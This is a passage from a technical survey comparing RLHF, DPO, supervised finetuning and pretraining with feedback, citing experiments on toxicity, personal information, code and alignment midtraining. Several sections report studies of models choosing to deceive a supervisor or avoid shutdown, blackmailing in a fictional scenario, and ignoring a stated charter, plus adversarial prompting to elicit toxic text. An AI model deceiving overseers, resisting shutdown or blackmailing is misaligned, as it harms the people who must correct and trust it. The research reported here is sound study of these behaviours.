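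The algorithm trains the policy by sampling a response y from a distribution q and taking an SFT step on it, weighted by P(y)/q(y), where P is the target before division by Z. The ratio corrects for responses that q produces too often or too rarely. At first, q is the original model, and the algorithm replaces it with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target than q is. Updating q helps when the desired feature is rare. One task required the word "Wikileaks", which appeared in about 8 of every 100,000 samples from GPT-2, so plain filtering would have discarded nearly all of them. Khalifa and colleagues note that if q were equal to the target, the procedure would be ordinary supervised training with unlimited examples.

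The update resembles reinforcement learning with P(y)/π(y) as the reward, but Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* why the two differ. This "reward" depends on the policy, and its average over the policy's own responses is Σ π(y) × P(y)/π(y) = Z for every policy, so there is nothing to maximise. The KL-penalised reward also depends on the policy, but the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can handle it. On these grounds, Korbak's thesis describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

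Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with PPO plus a KL penalty, and with plain reinforcement learning, on 17 tasks that required a word, a topic or a tone. Their policies came closest to the target and trained more stably, though PPO got slightly higher reward. When the task was to write very positive text, PPO produced one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. Another policy, trained to maximise P, produced that sentence every time. Khalifa and colleagues trained their own policy to match the same P, so this comparison shows the difference between maximising and matching most clearly.

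The method also fell short when the researchers asked for biographies of scientists only, half of them about women. Of the biographies it produced, 75% were about scientists and 29% were about women. The tasks were much simpler than following instructions, and none of the rewards came from human comparisons.

### Deriving DPO from the target

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same target distribution to avoid training a separate reward model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as reading the solution in reverse, since DPO calculates the reward for which a given policy would be best rather than the best policy for a given reward.

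Let x be the prompt. Taking logarithms in the formula for the target and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

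loss = − log σ( β × log[ π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ] − β × log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

We can check this on the example with β = 1. C's probability rises from 0.05 under the reference model to 0.21 under the target, a log ratio of 1.44, while A's falls from 0.70 to 0.40, a log ratio of −0.56. The difference is 2.00, which equals the gap between their rewards. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. The loss has to divide by the reference model's probabilities because C is still less likely than A under the target, and a loss that compared raw probabilities would count this ordering as an error.

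*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) takes the target distribution directly from Korbak, Perez and Buckley when it explains DPO, which it describes as an offline, supervised objective. DPO therefore trains on a fixed dataset and is simple, like SFT, but in theory has the same optimum as RLHF.

However, DPO reaches the RLHF target only if the comparisons cover the responses that the policy might give. If the only comparison is between A and C, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives B a probability of 0.98 and divides the rest between A and C in the right ratio therefore has the same loss as the target. PPO would penalise that policy for drifting from the reference model, because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, and most of those would be B.

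### Supervised finetuning as a bound on reward

As the previous section described, Qin and Springenberg argue that SFT on curated data maximises a lower bound on average reward, which is another connection between the two methods. They trace the bound to reward-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning technique from the 1990s and 2000s, so this connection is much older than language models.

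A bound can have a different optimum from the quantity it bounds. Average reward is highest when the policy always gives C, but if the data come from the reference model and each response is weighted in proportion to its reward, the bound is highest when the policy's probabilities are (0, 0.71, 0.29). A single round of SFT cannot make the policy always give C, because the dataset fixes the target distribution.

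Repeated rounds remove this protection. If a model matched its best-of-4 data perfectly and then generated the samples for the next round, the probability of C would rise from 0.05 to 0.19 after one round, 0.56 after two and 0.96 after three, and would approach 1 with further rounds. Supervised training on a model's own best responses therefore approaches the same collapsed optimum as reinforcement learning without a penalty, if developers repeat it enough times.

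Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar instability when training on a fixed dataset. They studied dynamic finetuning, which weights each example by the probability the model already gives it, and proved that this tightens the bound. But examples the model favours get more weight, which makes them more likely and raises their weight again, so the model drifts. To counter this, they add a penalty on KL(base, model).

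LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4% on medical tests before finetuning. Training on 10,000 medical questions raised its score to 33.4% with SFT but lowered it to 29.2% with dynamic finetuning. Adding a KL penalty raised the dynamic finetuning score to 42.0% but lowered the SFT score to 31.0%, slightly below the base model. With 10,000 mathematics problems and a different base model, dynamic finetuning scored 27.8% without the penalty and 28.8% with it. A KL penalty can therefore make a large difference in supervised training, but its value depends on how far the rest of the loss would otherwise move the model.

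The stronger claim that SFT is a special case of reinforcement learning is less convincing. *GFT* (2026) reaches it by rewriting the SFT gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient. The policy gets a reward only when it reproduces the demonstration exactly, and the reward is one divided by the demonstration's probability. This usefully shows that SFT puts the most weight on the demonstrations the model is least likely to produce, since a demonstration with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of 100 and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 2. But the average reward is 1 for any policy that can produce the demonstration, so, as with distributional control, the gradient has the form of reinforcement learning without a reward to maximise. The bound is more informative because it starts from a reward whose average the policy can increase.

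### Testing the double dissociation argument

In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues argue from these equivalences that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence, and that "reinforcement learning" is just another description that happens to fit. They borrow the idea of a double dissociation from psychologists, who separate two abilities by finding some people who have lost only the first and others who have lost only the second. Reinforcement learning without KL minimisation makes language models degenerate, while KL minimisation without reinforcement learning works well.

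The half about degeneration had good support in 2022, including the runs without a penalty by Jaques and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues. Later practice has weakened it, since some recent recipes train on checkable answers with no KL penalty and still produce useful models. These recipes are consistent with the collapse result because a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to every correct solution, however worded, so the optimum isn't a single response. Each run also starts from a capable model and stops after a limited number of updates, and in mathematics some loss of variety does little harm.

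The evidence for the half of the claim about KL minimisation comes from distributional control and ordinary SFT, which both work without reinforcement learning. But their targets also include human judgements, through a constraint in distributional control and through the choice of examples in SFT. Minimising only the divergence from the reference model would leave the model unchanged. The comparison therefore distinguishes maximising a preference from matching a distribution built from it, but it doesn't show that the preference contributes less than the KL term.

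*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this view more directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, the policy class contains the best solution and optimisation is exact. They then compared two ways of training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. One applied DPO to the human comparisons. The other trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both used the same initial model, loss, form of regularisation and number of updates, but training on the policy's own summaries worked better.

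The two runs differed in the source of their training pairs. Both used the DPO loss with the same kind of KL term, and neither used PPO, so neither divergence minimisation nor PPO's clipping and value function can explain the difference in their results. Swamy and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it. They attribute the gap to judging being easier to learn than writing. Whether or not that explanation is right, the two runs show that methods with the same optimum can produce different models after finite training on a finite dataset.

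### What the theory leaves open

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis takes the reward model as given, even though the model makes errors and the labelers behind it may not represent the general population. They also note that the theory gives little help in choosing settings such as β. Nor does it explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(policy, reference) during RLHF, as researchers at Anthropic found in 2022.

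The target formula partly explains that pattern. Suppose rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The target's average reward is then s²/β higher than the reference model's, at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain equals s × √(2 × KL). As β falls, the targets follow a square-root law exactly. But a training run keeps β fixed as it moves gradually away from the reference model, and the theory does not require it to pass through the optimum for every larger β on the way.

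The missing guidance on β matters for models like InstructGPT. Its β was 0.02, so if the reward model overrates a strange response by one point, the exact target makes that response e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times too likely relative to the others. The formula is exact only for the models trained without the pretraining term, which shifts the optimum. A run of 256,000 samples would probably not include most of these overrated responses. With an imperfect reward model, a policy that falls well short of its target may therefore be better than one that reaches it.

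## The case for using feedback during pretraining

Korbak and colleagues (2023) argue that feedback should be used during pretraining, before reinforcement learning or supervised finetuning (SFT), because both have to remove habits that the base model has already learned. They cite evidence that large models are resistant to forgetting their training data, and more so as they get larger.

Korbak and colleagues propose keeping bad text in the pretraining data and scoring all the data, so that the model can learn from the bad text without producing more of it. They reject deleting the bad text before pretraining because good text is already scarce, and because a less varied dataset can make a model less robust and strengthen its social biases.

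### Small models trained with feedback from the start

Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They trained each one on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computation at that size. They chose three tasks for which a program could supply the feedback:

| Task | Training text | Score (lower is better) |
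|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Probability that the text is toxic, according to a classifier |
| Avoiding personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Detected items per character |
| Following Python's style guide | 1.5 million Python files | Style violations per character |

They compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use these scores. The five included filtering, reward weighting and conditional training, which labels each sentence or line of code as good or bad. Another was advantage-weighted regression, which subtracts an estimate of the expected reward before weighting, much as PPO does.

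The fifth was unlikelihood training, which uses the ordinary loss on good text but adds −log(1 − p) for every token of bad text, where p is the token's probability. A bad token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The penalty shrinks toward zero as the token becomes unlikely, which avoids the runaway effect of reversing the SFT loss.

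Conditional training gave the best overall results. The average toxicity score of the model's samples was 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower than the 0.0141 after standard pretraining, and it was still falling when training ended. Conditional training also slightly improved accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, but it was worse than standard pretraining at writing working code.

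Filtering reduced bad text about as well, but it moved the model furthest from GPT-3 on personal information and code style. The researchers used distance from GPT-3 as a rough measure of lost ability. The two weighting methods helped only a little. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but poorly on the other tasks.

To compare pretraining with finetuning, the researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and gave them feedback for the remaining tokens. Every model therefore saw about the same amount of text. These are the scores for personal information:

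| Training | Tokens without feedback | Tokens with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pretraining | 0 | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Finetuning for the last 50% | 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Finetuning for the last 10% | 2.97 billion | About 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

A score of 0.0013 means about one detected item every 770 characters, and 0.0023 means one every 435.

The paper calls pretraining with feedback "two to three times more effective" than the shorter finetuning run, but that run's score of 0.0023 is only about 1.8 times the pretraining score of 0.0013, and the ratio for the longer run is 1.4. The paper also attributes the score of 0.0023 to finetuning on 3.3 billion tokens. That is the size of the entire training set, so the correct figure is probably about 330 million, which the table uses.

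Conditional pretraining also made it harder to provoke models into producing toxic text or personal information. For personal information, an automated adversary needed ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts to raise the conditionally pretrained model's score as high as a finetuned model's score after one round. But none of the models was fully robust, and their scores were still rising after the tenth round.

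### Separating timing from the amount of feedback

More feedback, starting earlier, gave better models, but these results don't show whether the amount or the timing mattered. The model that received feedback from the start also received twice as much as one finetuned model and about ten times as much as the other. The amount alone could explain the three scores for personal information, which fell by 0.0005 with each additional 1.3 to 1.7 billion tokens with feedback. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model's alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback it receives.

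A direct test of timing would train every model on the same number of scored tokens and vary only the point in training at which they appeared. The experiment also used a single model size, so it could not test the claim that unlearning is harder in larger models.

The researchers left out their reinforcement learning runs, so the comparison covers only models finetuned with supervised losses. In his thesis, Korbak limits the conclusion accordingly, writing that feedback from the start tends to work better than feedback used only during supervised finetuning. Even the shorter finetuning run used 10% of the training tokens, a generous share compared with the 0.2% to 1.6% used in the instruction-finetuning work that the researchers cite.

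Another limitation is that the programs that gave feedback on the training text also scored the finished models, so a model could get better results by learning a program's quirks. For example, the detector of personal information counted any mention of a person, place or organisation, so a harmless sentence about Paris raised the score.

Sentences are also much easier to score for toxicity than for the qualities InstructGPT's labelers judged. Whether a response is helpful depends on what the user asked, and most web pages don't answer anyone's request. Pretraining with feedback therefore suits preferences about what a text contains better than preferences about how an assistant should respond.

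### Rewriting harmful text

Later researchers used larger models and changed the pretraining text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Other language models rated the web text for harmfulness and rewrote the harmful passages. They turned moderately harmful passages into explanations with context and warnings, and the worst into short lessons about why something is wrong or dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request.

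The researchers also inserted a special token at random points in harmful text. During generation, the decoding algorithm tracks several continuations at once and discards the half most likely to be followed by this token. This resembles conditional training, but it steers the model away from a bad label instead of towards a good one.

After pretraining, all the models received the same kind of supervised safety training, and all then complied with almost no harmful requests. The difference appeared when the researchers finetuned them again on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

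| Pretraining text | Compliance after mathematics finetuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full method, with tags and tag-aware generation | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the models less safe, although it had done well in the 2023 experiments. Those experiments, by Korbak and colleagues, mostly measured what a model writes without a prompt, and a model trained on little toxic text will rarely produce any. Maini and colleagues instead measured how a model responds to harmful requests, which it may not recognise as harmful if it was never trained on such material.

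Maini and colleagues also trained a model with the tags added only during finetuning. After the mathematics training, it complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining. But the model with tags in pretraining appears to have been trained with the full method, while the other started from ordinary pretraining, so some of the difference may come from the rewritten text.

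*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test whether pretraining should include the rewritten text from the start. The rewritten text was introduced after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, with only safe text used until then. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the safest models. When generation used the tags, starting at 0% was best, probably because those models had more time to learn what the tags meant. Introducing the rewritten text as early as possible is therefore not always best.

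### Whether the gains survive later training

A developer who adds feedback to pretraining will still finetune the model afterwards, so the gains matter only if they last through finetuning. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. About 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice and acts well. The researchers then asked the models thousands of questions, each with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving a supervisor or avoiding shutdown.

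The base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. After both models received the same SFT and DPO and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The finetuning data mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking, so finetuning aimed at those behaviours might have closed more of the gap. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

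Korbak, by then at OpenAI, led a test on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes midtraining the model on 340 million tokens of the same documents, which means training it further on pretraining-style text between the main pretraining run and finetuning. The team then used SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

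The documents still had a small effect on the original two-choice questions. They made no significant difference on average in realistic tests where the model acted on its own as an agent. In chat tests, documents about badly behaved AI systems helped about as much as documents about well-behaved ones. The researchers suggest that both kinds may simply have made alignment more salient to the model. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similarly puzzling result, in which a model trained on documents about misbehaviour also ended up better than the ordinary model after finetuning.

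Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI systems. This lowered a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and the model continued to improve.

The two companies used different documents, but their reinforcement learning also differed. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems, while Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour. The gains may therefore last best when later training supports them.

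The results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some midtraining documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of fair allocation, and others described dispatchers who always chose the cheapest crew. The researchers then finetuned the models on 8,192 examples where both principles led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where they led to different choices.

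GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the finetuning examples (2%) with cases that favoured the cheapest crew, which lowered the rate to 13%. The model's answers to questions still described the charter accurately and expressed a preference for following rules over profit.

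The effect also depended on the type of finetuning. In a different model, Gemma-4-26B, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in one artificial setting, so the direction of the effects is more informative than the exact percentages.

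A more recent method related to conditional training gives similarly mixed results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents to teach it that unsafe behaviour belongs only in contexts marked with the new token. They then finetuned the model on risky financial, medical and sporting advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. They wanted the model to keep harmless features of the data, such as answering in German, without becoming generally unsafe.

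In a 120-billion-parameter model, this lowered the rate of risky advice from 49% to 21%. The method did not work reliably in related models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. It also did no better than simply telling the model during finetuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice, which needs no midtraining.

### How deep finetuned behaviour goes

The argument for using feedback early also depends on whether finetuning changes a model only superficially. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how easily finetuning could be reversed. They finetuned models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews started out more positive, but they became negative faster and ended up less positive. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as a model settling near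 its pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe conversations.

The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is the most relevant evidence for Korbak and colleagues' claim about size, though the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

Ji and colleagues attribute the effect to the relative sizes of the datasets. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the finetuning set, their theorem predicts that a small amount of new data will damage the model's fit to the finetuning set about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining set. But the theorem treats all the data as one mixture and ignores their order. In the experiments by Baines and colleagues, 164 late examples outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier documents, so dataset size alone cannot determine which behaviour the model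 shows.

Other evidence also suggests that finetuning can be shallow. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which finetuning mainly changed a model's later layers rather than its more basic representations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one scenario when they gave the AI system a different name. This suggests the model had learned how Claude should behave but didn't fully apply it to AI systems in general. The researchers think the model fell back on expectations from pretraining because its safety training contained almost no examples of an AI system using tools.

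However, the same researchers got large improvements from finetuning. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in situations much like the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then tried 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas and explained its reasons. This lowered the rate to about 1%, although the conversations looked very different from the test.

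Reinforcement learning can have broad effects too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model in realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. They report that the model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. Together with Anthropic's results, this makes it unlikely that finetuned behaviour is always shallow. Varied examples that include reasons can change a model more generally than narrow examples, which seem to produce narrow changes.

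### Changing preferences and the cost of starting again

Defenders of finetuning also make the practical objection that preferences change. Suppose a developer labels every sentence that contains a swear word as bad, and later decides that mild swearing is acceptable in fiction. A developer who used finetuning can revise some examples and train again from the same base model. Conditional pretraining makes the old judgement part of the base model, so fully removing it would mean relabelling the text and repeating the whole pretraining run. Different customers may also want different behaviour from the same model.

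Korbak and colleagues address a different concern, the compute needed to score the text. They point out that scoring takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the reward model can be much smaller than the model in training. That makes the first run practical, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to pretrain again. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, for a model far smaller than today's leading ones. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of their experiments on training data because it let them try many versions quickly.

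A compromise is to use feedback only near the end of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after finetuning if they saw the added documents throughout pretraining, and 15.2% of the time if they saw about a tenth as many in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. At the same processor time per token, that stage would take roughly 40 processor hours, and a developer could repeat it whenever the documents changed.

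If a short stage of feedback at the end of pretraining works nearly as well as feedback throughout, that answers much of the objection about cost. But it also weakens the original argument, because it means the model can change habits it has already learned and doesn't need feedback from the start. The late stage is also close to SFT, and differs mainly in training on documents instead of conversations.

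## Does reinforcement learning give better behaviour than supervised finetuning?

In a fair comparison, reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning (SFT) would start from the same model and use the same human judgements. If both need a reward model, they should share one. They should also get about the same number of sampled responses and the same amount of compute.

These factors can't all be matched exactly, because the methods use compute differently. InstructGPT's PPO run sampled 256,000 responses, enough to choose the best of eight for each of 32,000 prompts. But PPO also trains a value function, and DPO needs no new samples. Published comparisons therefore control some factors and let others vary. InstructGPT beat its SFT baseline, but that comparison controls for little beyond the base model. The best experiments change only the source of the training responses.

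The source of the reward matters too. A method that performs better on programming problems, where test cases catch nearly every error, may not perform better when people judge the responses.

### Best-of-n finetuning and PPO on human preferences

Meta used both methods in turn on its Llama 2 chat models, which have up to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the developers used best-of-n finetuning, which they call rejection sampling, up to the fourth version and then added PPO. By the third version, before PPO was added, Meta's own reward models already scored the chat model's answers above ChatGPT's more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety.

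We can't tell from this history how much PPO added, because Meta also collected new human comparisons and updated the reward models between versions. Meta kept using best-of-n for Llama 3, typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt and adding the response with the highest reward-model score to the SFT data (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a much more controlled comparison in *AlpacaFarm*. They finetuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example responses, then sampled pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions from this SFT model. Crowdworkers chose the better response in each pair. Every method started from the same SFT model and used the same comparisons, including to train a reward model if the method needed one. The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and other models replacing the crowdworkers in both training and evaluation.

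The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions, with standard errors of just under 2 points:

| Method | What it does with the comparisons | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises a reward model's score, with a KL penalty | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1024 | Picks the highest-scoring of 1,024 responses, without further training | 50.7% | 45.0% |
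| Expert iteration | Finetunes on best-of-n responses to new instructions | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Starting SFT model | Does not use them | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Binary FeedME | Finetunes on the preferred response in each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| DPO | Trains directly on the pairs | Not tested | 46.8% |
| Reward conditioning | Labels each response as preferred or not | Not tested | 32.4% |

PPO beat expert iteration by 9 points with human feedback, too large a gap to be chance. Both used a reward model and the model's own responses, so this is good evidence that PPO made better use of the same judgements. Expert iteration also did worse than the best-of-n sampling it was trained to imitate, so finetuning on the selected responses lost some of the benefit of selecting them.

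The supervised methods in this test were fairly basic, though. Binary FeedME trained on the better of two responses even when both were poor, whereas OpenAI's FeedME used only top-rated responses. Expert iteration, as Dubois and colleagues describe it, generates responses and then finetunes on them. RAFT repeats that cycle many times, and PPO samples from the changing policy throughout training.

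Response length also complicates the comparison. The SFT model's responses averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges tended to prefer longer responses, so part of PPO's lead over the SFT model may be due to length. The same bias probably explains why the crowdworkers rated this 7B model slightly above ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to keep its responses short.

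### DPO against PPO

DPO is a harder baseline for reinforcement learning to beat than imitation, because it also learns from the rejected responses. DPO tied with PPO in the simulated half of the *AlpacaFarm* experiment.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a modest advantage for PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on a public collection of about 170,000 comparisons between assistant responses, and had GPT-4 judge the results. PPO beat DPO in 42% of cases, lost in 30% and tied in the rest. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model generates new responses and a reward model labels them. PPO's lead over this version was smaller, with 36% wins and 28% losses.

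The researchers tuned PPO by normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. On the assistant task, these changes raised the average score, as measured by a separate reward model, only from 0.706 to 0.718, so the extra tuning probably doesn't explain PPO's lead there. They made a much larger difference on code.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets, starting from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each dataset, DPO trained the model directly on the comparisons, while PPO sampled responses to the same prompts and scored them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons. PPO had a higher average score across 11 benchmarks for every dataset, but by only 0.7 points overall.

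This small average hides larger differences between skills:

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The safety result comes almost entirely from one dataset, in which volunteers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better response. Training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 for the SFT model to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point.

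The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, while switching from DPO to PPO added at most 1.2 points. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to improve the preference data first.

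These studies still changed the algorithm and the source of the responses at the same time. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* avoids this by using the DPO loss in both arms and changing only whether the pairs come from the fixed dataset or from the policy's own summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, training on the policy's own summaries won by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. They had also tuned ordinary DPO until it scored well above previously published results, so a weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gap.

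For human preferences, the controlled evidence favours methods that score the model's own responses. The evidence for PPO in particular is less clear, because iterative DPO also does this and performs nearly as well.

### Programming problems with test cases

Xu and colleagues also trained Code Llama models on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the researchers sampled five programs per problem and used the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. The table shows the share of introductory problems that each model solved in five attempts:

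| Model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO's advantage over SFT grew with model size and problem difficulty. On competition problems, the 34B model solved 3.9% after SFT and 9.1% after PPO. The two methods tied at 7B, possibly because a small model produces too few correct programs for PPO to reinforce.

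These results depended on tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the later improvements, PPO lowered the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, and a team that stopped there would have concluded that reinforcement learning was harmful.

DPO's failure is harder to explain. On a more difficult set of contest problems, ordinary DPO produced no correct programs, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO solved 3.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for SFT and 22.4% for PPO. The test cases gave almost perfect feedback, so errors in a reward model can't be responsible. Evidently, training on good labels and examples of bad responses can still fail if the loss function is poorly suited to learning from them.

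### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

A model that does well on problems like its training examples may have learned a general skill or only a narrow habit. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference by changing the rules after training. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both text and images.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four card values into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt stated the new rules each time.

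The researchers first gave the model some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. A program checked each answer, and the model could try again after reading the program's response. Results under the new rules were as follows, with success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation:

| Task | Shared starting point | More SFT | PPO |
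|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

With more SFT, the model lost nearly all of its ability to navigate with relative directions, which it had been good at. PPO improved every score, but its gains in the card game were small, and most of the difference between the methods there came from SFT making the model worse.

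The results were similar when the test images looked different from the training images. After training on black cards, the model's score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with PPO and fell to 13.7% with more SFT. After training on routes in New York, its score on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with PPO and fell to 11.1% with more SFT.

These results don't fully support the paper's title. PPO failed when Chu and colleagues started it from the base model, whose long, rambling answers gave the checking program nothing to reward. It also couldn't restore performance under new rules when they started it from a model that had received too much SFT. In the text card game, PPO improved performance under the new rules by 6.0 points when training allowed ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.5 when it allowed one.

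The SFT examples were also narrow. They contained no long written reasoning, which Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, identify as one reason for the poor result. They finetuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions in which a larger model reasoned at length and reached the correct answer. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved, but some other skills had got worse, as in earlier studies. With further passes, most of these skills recovered and then rose above the base model's level:

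| Test | Base model | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 66.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% |

Repeating examples helped even when the number of updates stayed the same. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over all 20,000. A researcher who stopped after one pass could easily conclude that SFT doesn't generalise.

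Ren and colleagues also trained the model on solutions to an arithmetic game called Countdown, again with long written reasoning. This raised the science score from 44.1% to 53.0%, although the game contains no science. The solutions include checking work and abandoning bad approaches, and these habits seem to carry over. By contrast, finetuning on lower-quality mathematics solutions reduced the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

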